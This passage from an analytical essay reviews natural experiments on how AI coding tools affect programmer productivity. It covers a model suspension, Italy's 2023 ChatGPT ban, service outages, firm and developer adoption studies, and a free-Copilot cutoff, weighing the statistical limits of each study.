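pull requests a day. Parallel trends clearly fails, and Hua rightly does not use this figure as a main result.

Hua's analysis also left out much of the developers' work. Of the 253 developers who opened pull requests during the suspension, only 84 opened one that credited Claude. The others may have worked by hand, switched to another company's agent or omitted the credit line. When Hua reran the analysis on all their pull requests, credited or not, the estimated change in the merge rate was +0.5 points, but Fable 5 had written so few of these that any effect would be heavily diluted. In another version, which gave each developer equal weight, the estimate was +3.6 points, with an interval from +0.1 to +7.1. This was the only significant rise in the merge rate among Hua's checks on the suspension.

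Hua also looked at five ordinary model upgrades in 2026, comparing 1,208 developers' pull requests in the week before each release and the week after. The merge rate changed by −0.9 points (−1.9 to +0.2). Across six upgrades, developers who switched merged 2.4% more pull requests a week than those who did not (−4.9% to +10.2%). These intervals are narrower, but the developers chose when to switch, and a week is again a short time. The results make a large jump in merged work unlikely in the first days with a new model, but they are compatible with developers saving a good deal of time.

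### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns from the start of April 2023 until April 28. Unlike the Fable 5 suspension, the block removed a company's whole chatbot. Two groups of economists used the block to study programmers and reached different conclusions.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, compared more than 36,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain over the four working days before Italy's ChatGPT ban and the four after it, a window cut short by Good Friday. The ban had no significant effect on overall output. The estimated chance that an Italian user produced anything on a given day rose by 0.6 percentage points from an average of about 23%. Relative to that average, the uncertainty range runs from a fall of roughly 4% to a rise of 9%. Italian users closed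 fewer issues (bug reports and requests), but those with newer accounts, whom the study treats as less experienced, produced more without ChatGPT, especially in the first two days.

*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks, including the four weeks of the ban. It found that losing ChatGPT cut productivity by 6.4%, and that the productivity gains from ChatGPT had gone mainly to novices. The productivity measure adds up new projects, commits (saved changes to code) and pull requests, but about 90% of the total is commits.

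The longer window is an advantage, since a project that takes weeks will not show much change in four days. But the 6.4% drop looks large given how few developers may have lost access. Suppose 30% of Italian developers used ChatGPT for work in early 2023, and a third of those got around the block. Then only 20% lost access, and their output would have had to fall by 32% on average to lower the overall average by 6.4%. That is a large drop from losing a chatbot that could not yet edit files.

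Users could easily get round the block by hiding their location with a virtual private network (VPN). Kreitmeir and Raschky found a sudden jump in Italian searches for VPNs and in the use of Tor, a network that also hides a user's location. Developers could also use GitHub Copilot, which kept working. Bonabi and colleagues argue from their own checks that workarounds and substitutes made little difference, though neither group of researchers could see which developers used them.

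Besides diluting the estimate, workarounds can reduce output because they take time. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) reported in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, an earlier version of their paper, that Italian developers' output fell by about 50% in the first two business days of the ban and then recovered. They thought the time people spent evading the ban was a likely cause. If so, the drop mostly reflected the disruption of a sudden ban rather than ChatGPT's usefulness for programming.

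That 50% figure still circulates, but it is weak evidence, and the 2024 version replaced it. It refers to software releases, which a user made on only 2.4% of days. It is also the only statistically significant result among the table's 16 estimates of the ban's effect, which cover four outcomes, two kinds of user and two periods. Even if the ban had no effect, 16 tests at the 5% level would produce about one significant result by chance.

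Both groups of researchers calculated their margins of error as if each developer were separate evidence, but the ban happened once, in one country. Anything else that changed in Italy that month would look like an effect of losing ChatGPT. The usual confidence interval leaves out this uncertainty, and studying more users would not remove it.

A better approach is to look at the people who should be most affected by losing AI. *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (2025), a study of financial analysts, found that the ban made their forecasts less accurate. Accuracy fell more among analysts whose earlier reports showed signs of AI use, as one would expect if losing AI caused the decline. The equivalent for programmers today would be to compare heavy and light users of an agent when it becomes unavailable.

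### Outages that last a few hours

AI services also break down without warning. *Does Generative AI Facilitate Investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) used ChatGPT outages to test whether investors rely on the chatbot. During eight major outages between February and August 2023, trading volume on the New York Stock Exchange was about 6% below average, according to SMU, the Singapore university where Cheng teaches. This is good evidence that people were using ChatGPT to trade, but it doesn't show whether ChatGPT helped them trade well.

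An outage of a few hours is a poor guide to AI's effect on productivity because people can postpone work. A programmer who planned to spend the morning on a task with AI can answer email until the service returns and do the task in the afternoon. Output on the task drops to zero during the outage, but the day's total may hardly change. Someone who lost AI for three months would have to choose different projects, ask colleagues for help and get used to writing code by hand again. Outages are too short to show the effects of these adjustments. They may also happen when demand is unusually high, so the affected hours may be atypical.

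Short outages are more useful for measuring what people have learned from AI. NBER's *The Economics of Generative AI* describes customer-support workers whose AI system, trained on successful conversations, suggested what to say. When the system went down, workers who had been using it still outperformed those who never had. Suppose that workers without the system resolve 2.0 problems an hour, while users resolve 2.5 with it and 2.2 during an outage. Users lose only 0.3 during the outage, although introducing the system added 0.5, because they kept some of what it taught them. Users might also outperform non-users because the firm gave the system to better workers first.

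### When firms adopt AI tools

Bans and outages are rare, but thousands of firms have adopted AI tools on different dates. Researchers can compare firms that have adopted them with firms that have not yet, although in this case somebody chose the timing.

Chen and Stratton followed 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026, using records from Jellyfish, a company whose software tracks the work of engineering teams. They estimated separate effects for coding assistants, which suggest code or answer questions, and for agents.

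| Change after the firm adopts | Assistants | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12% | +30% |
| Commits | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5% | +23% |

All three effects of agents are statistically significant, but only the effect on commits is significant for assistants. The estimates are averages over whole firms, including engineers who never open the tool. If half of a firm's engineers use agents and the others are unaffected, a 20% rise in commits means 40% more from each user.

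The comparison is valid only if early adopters would otherwise have grown at the same pace as the rest. This could easily be false, because a firm that is hiring quickly or starting a big new product has more reason to buy coding tools, and its code would have grown without them. Chen and Stratton reply that security reviews, legal approval and small pilots take longer at some firms than at others, for reasons unrelated to growth. This is a persuasive explanation for a gap of a few months between firms, but less so for a gap of two years, which probably reflects how keen the management was.

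Early access to the first version of Copilot was even less typical. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (2025) treats Copilot's limited preview, which began in June 2021, as a natural experiment, but the paper's interviews suggest that access went mainly to employees of Microsoft and GitHub and to maintainers of popular projects.

Researchers can avoid comparing different people by comparing each person's own weeks with more and less AI use, but a busy week may contain more of both AI use and output. To address this, Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill (2026), in *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity*, compared weeks with the same amount of active coding time, using data on 16,223 Microsoft engineers over 43 weeks. They found that engineers completed more pull requests in weeks when they used Copilot more, with diminishing returns at high levels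 of use. Holding coding time fixed removes much of the busy-week problem. Engineers might still use Copilot more in weeks when the work suits it, though Heilman and colleagues tested for a shift toward easier kinds of task.

### From code to released software

More code is useful only if it ends up in software that people use. Chen and Stratton counted the tasks and larger projects that firms completed, and found small increases that chance could explain. For agents, they can rule out a rise of more than 12%, well below the 30% rise in lines of code. The tasks did not appear to get bigger, based on a model's predictions of how long each would take. Chen and Stratton attribute the gap between code written and work completed to slower code review.

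*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found the same pattern among more than 100,000 GitHub developers between 2022 and 2026. The table shows the combined effect of adopting code completion, then an agent that works alongside the developer, then one that works alone.

| Output measure | With all three tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3x |
| Files changed | 3.9x |
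| Commits | 2.8x |
| Pull requests | 2.5x |
| Projects worked on | 1.5x |
| Releases | 1.3x |

Each figure is average activity after adoption, relative to what Demirer and colleagues estimate it would otherwise have been. Commits rose by 180% and releases by 30%. They explain the difference by human work that AI does not speed up, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. In their model, extra code is a poor substitute for that work, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. In a simplified version with one stage and equal weights, if AI multiplies code by $C$ and human effort stays the same, output is multiplied by

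$$\left[\tfrac{1}{2}C^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}\right]^{-1/3}.$$

Doubling the amount of code raises output by 21%, multiplying it by 2.8 raises output by 24%, and an unlimited amount raises it by only 26%. Output would rise by more if developers moved their spare hours from coding to reviewing.

The number of releases is an imperfect measure of output too. A team that publishes a new version every month will still publish 12 a year if AI doubles what goes into each one. To see whether people use the extra software, Demirer and colleagues looked at four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps rose from mid-2025, but total use of apps in their first three months did not. Either many of the new apps are poor, or users have not found them yet. Software that companies write for themselves does not appear in these marketplaces.

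The size of the effects depends on an unusual comparison group. Many developers use AI privately, so someone who looks like a non-user on GitHub may still use it. Demirer and colleagues therefore matched each adopter with a similar developer in the same calendar week one year earlier, when fewer people had the tool. This keeps hidden users out of the comparison, but any other change on GitHub during that year also counts as an effect of AI.

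People may also adopt a tool because they are about to start a big project. Demirer and colleagues matched developers on their activity over the previous 12 weeks and on the day of adoption, and checked that adopting other, non-AI coding tools did not produce similar effects. These precautions are sensible, but matching on past activity cannot account for what a developer plans to do next month. A developer who installs an agent on Monday to build an app they have long had in mind will look far more productive by Friday, and some of that increase would have happened without the agent. I therefore expect the 180% to be too high, and the fall from commits to releases to be more reliable than either figure alone.

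### A cutoff for free Copilot

When GitHub began charging for Copilot in 2022, it kept the tool free for maintainers of popular open-source projects. Manuel Hoffmann and colleagues used this rule for a regression discontinuity, which compares people just above and just below a cutoff. These two groups should be very similar, so a sudden jump in output at the cutoff suggests that free access caused it. According to Bonabi and colleagues, the study found that developers with access to Copilot shifted their effort from managing projects to writing code.

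Some maintainers who qualify for free Copilot don't use it, and some who don't qualify buy it. Suppose 60% of maintainers just above the cutoff use Copilot and finish 20.4 tasks a month, while 40% of those just below it use Copilot and finish 20.0. The effect of using Copilot is then (20.4 − 20.0) / (0.60 − 0.40), or 2 tasks a month. This is the complier formula from encouragement trials. The result applies only to maintainers near the cutoff who would use Copilot if it were free but would not buy it. The formula also requires that maintainers cannot manipulate whether they qualify and that no other benefit starts at the cutoff.

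### Whose gain, and compared with what?

| Evidence | Whose gain | Period | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 suspension (Hua) | Developers who tried the model in its first three days | Five weeks in June and July 2026 | Mostly Opus 4.8 |
| Italy's ban (Kreitmeir and Raschky) | Developers in Italy, including those who never used ChatGPT | Four working days in 2023 | Copilot, other tools or ChatGPT through a VPN |
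| Italy's ban (Bonabi and colleagues) | The same | Four weeks in 2023 | The same |
| Firms' adoption (Chen and Stratton) | Firms that bought the tools | 2021 to 2026 | Firms without them, where some staff may use their own |
| Developers' adoption (Demirer and colleagues) | Developers who chose the tools | 2022 to 2026 | Similar developers a year earlier |
| Copilot cutoff (Hoffmann and colleagues) | Maintainers near the cutoff who would not pay | From 2022 | Working without Copilot |

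None of these events took all AI away for weeks from people who use agents every day. If one does, researchers will need records from before it began. Hua could study the suspension only because Claude Code was already labeling some pull requests with the model's name, and those labels did not show how long the work took. If a group of developers started logging their hours and AI use now, the next study would have a baseline for time as well as for merges.
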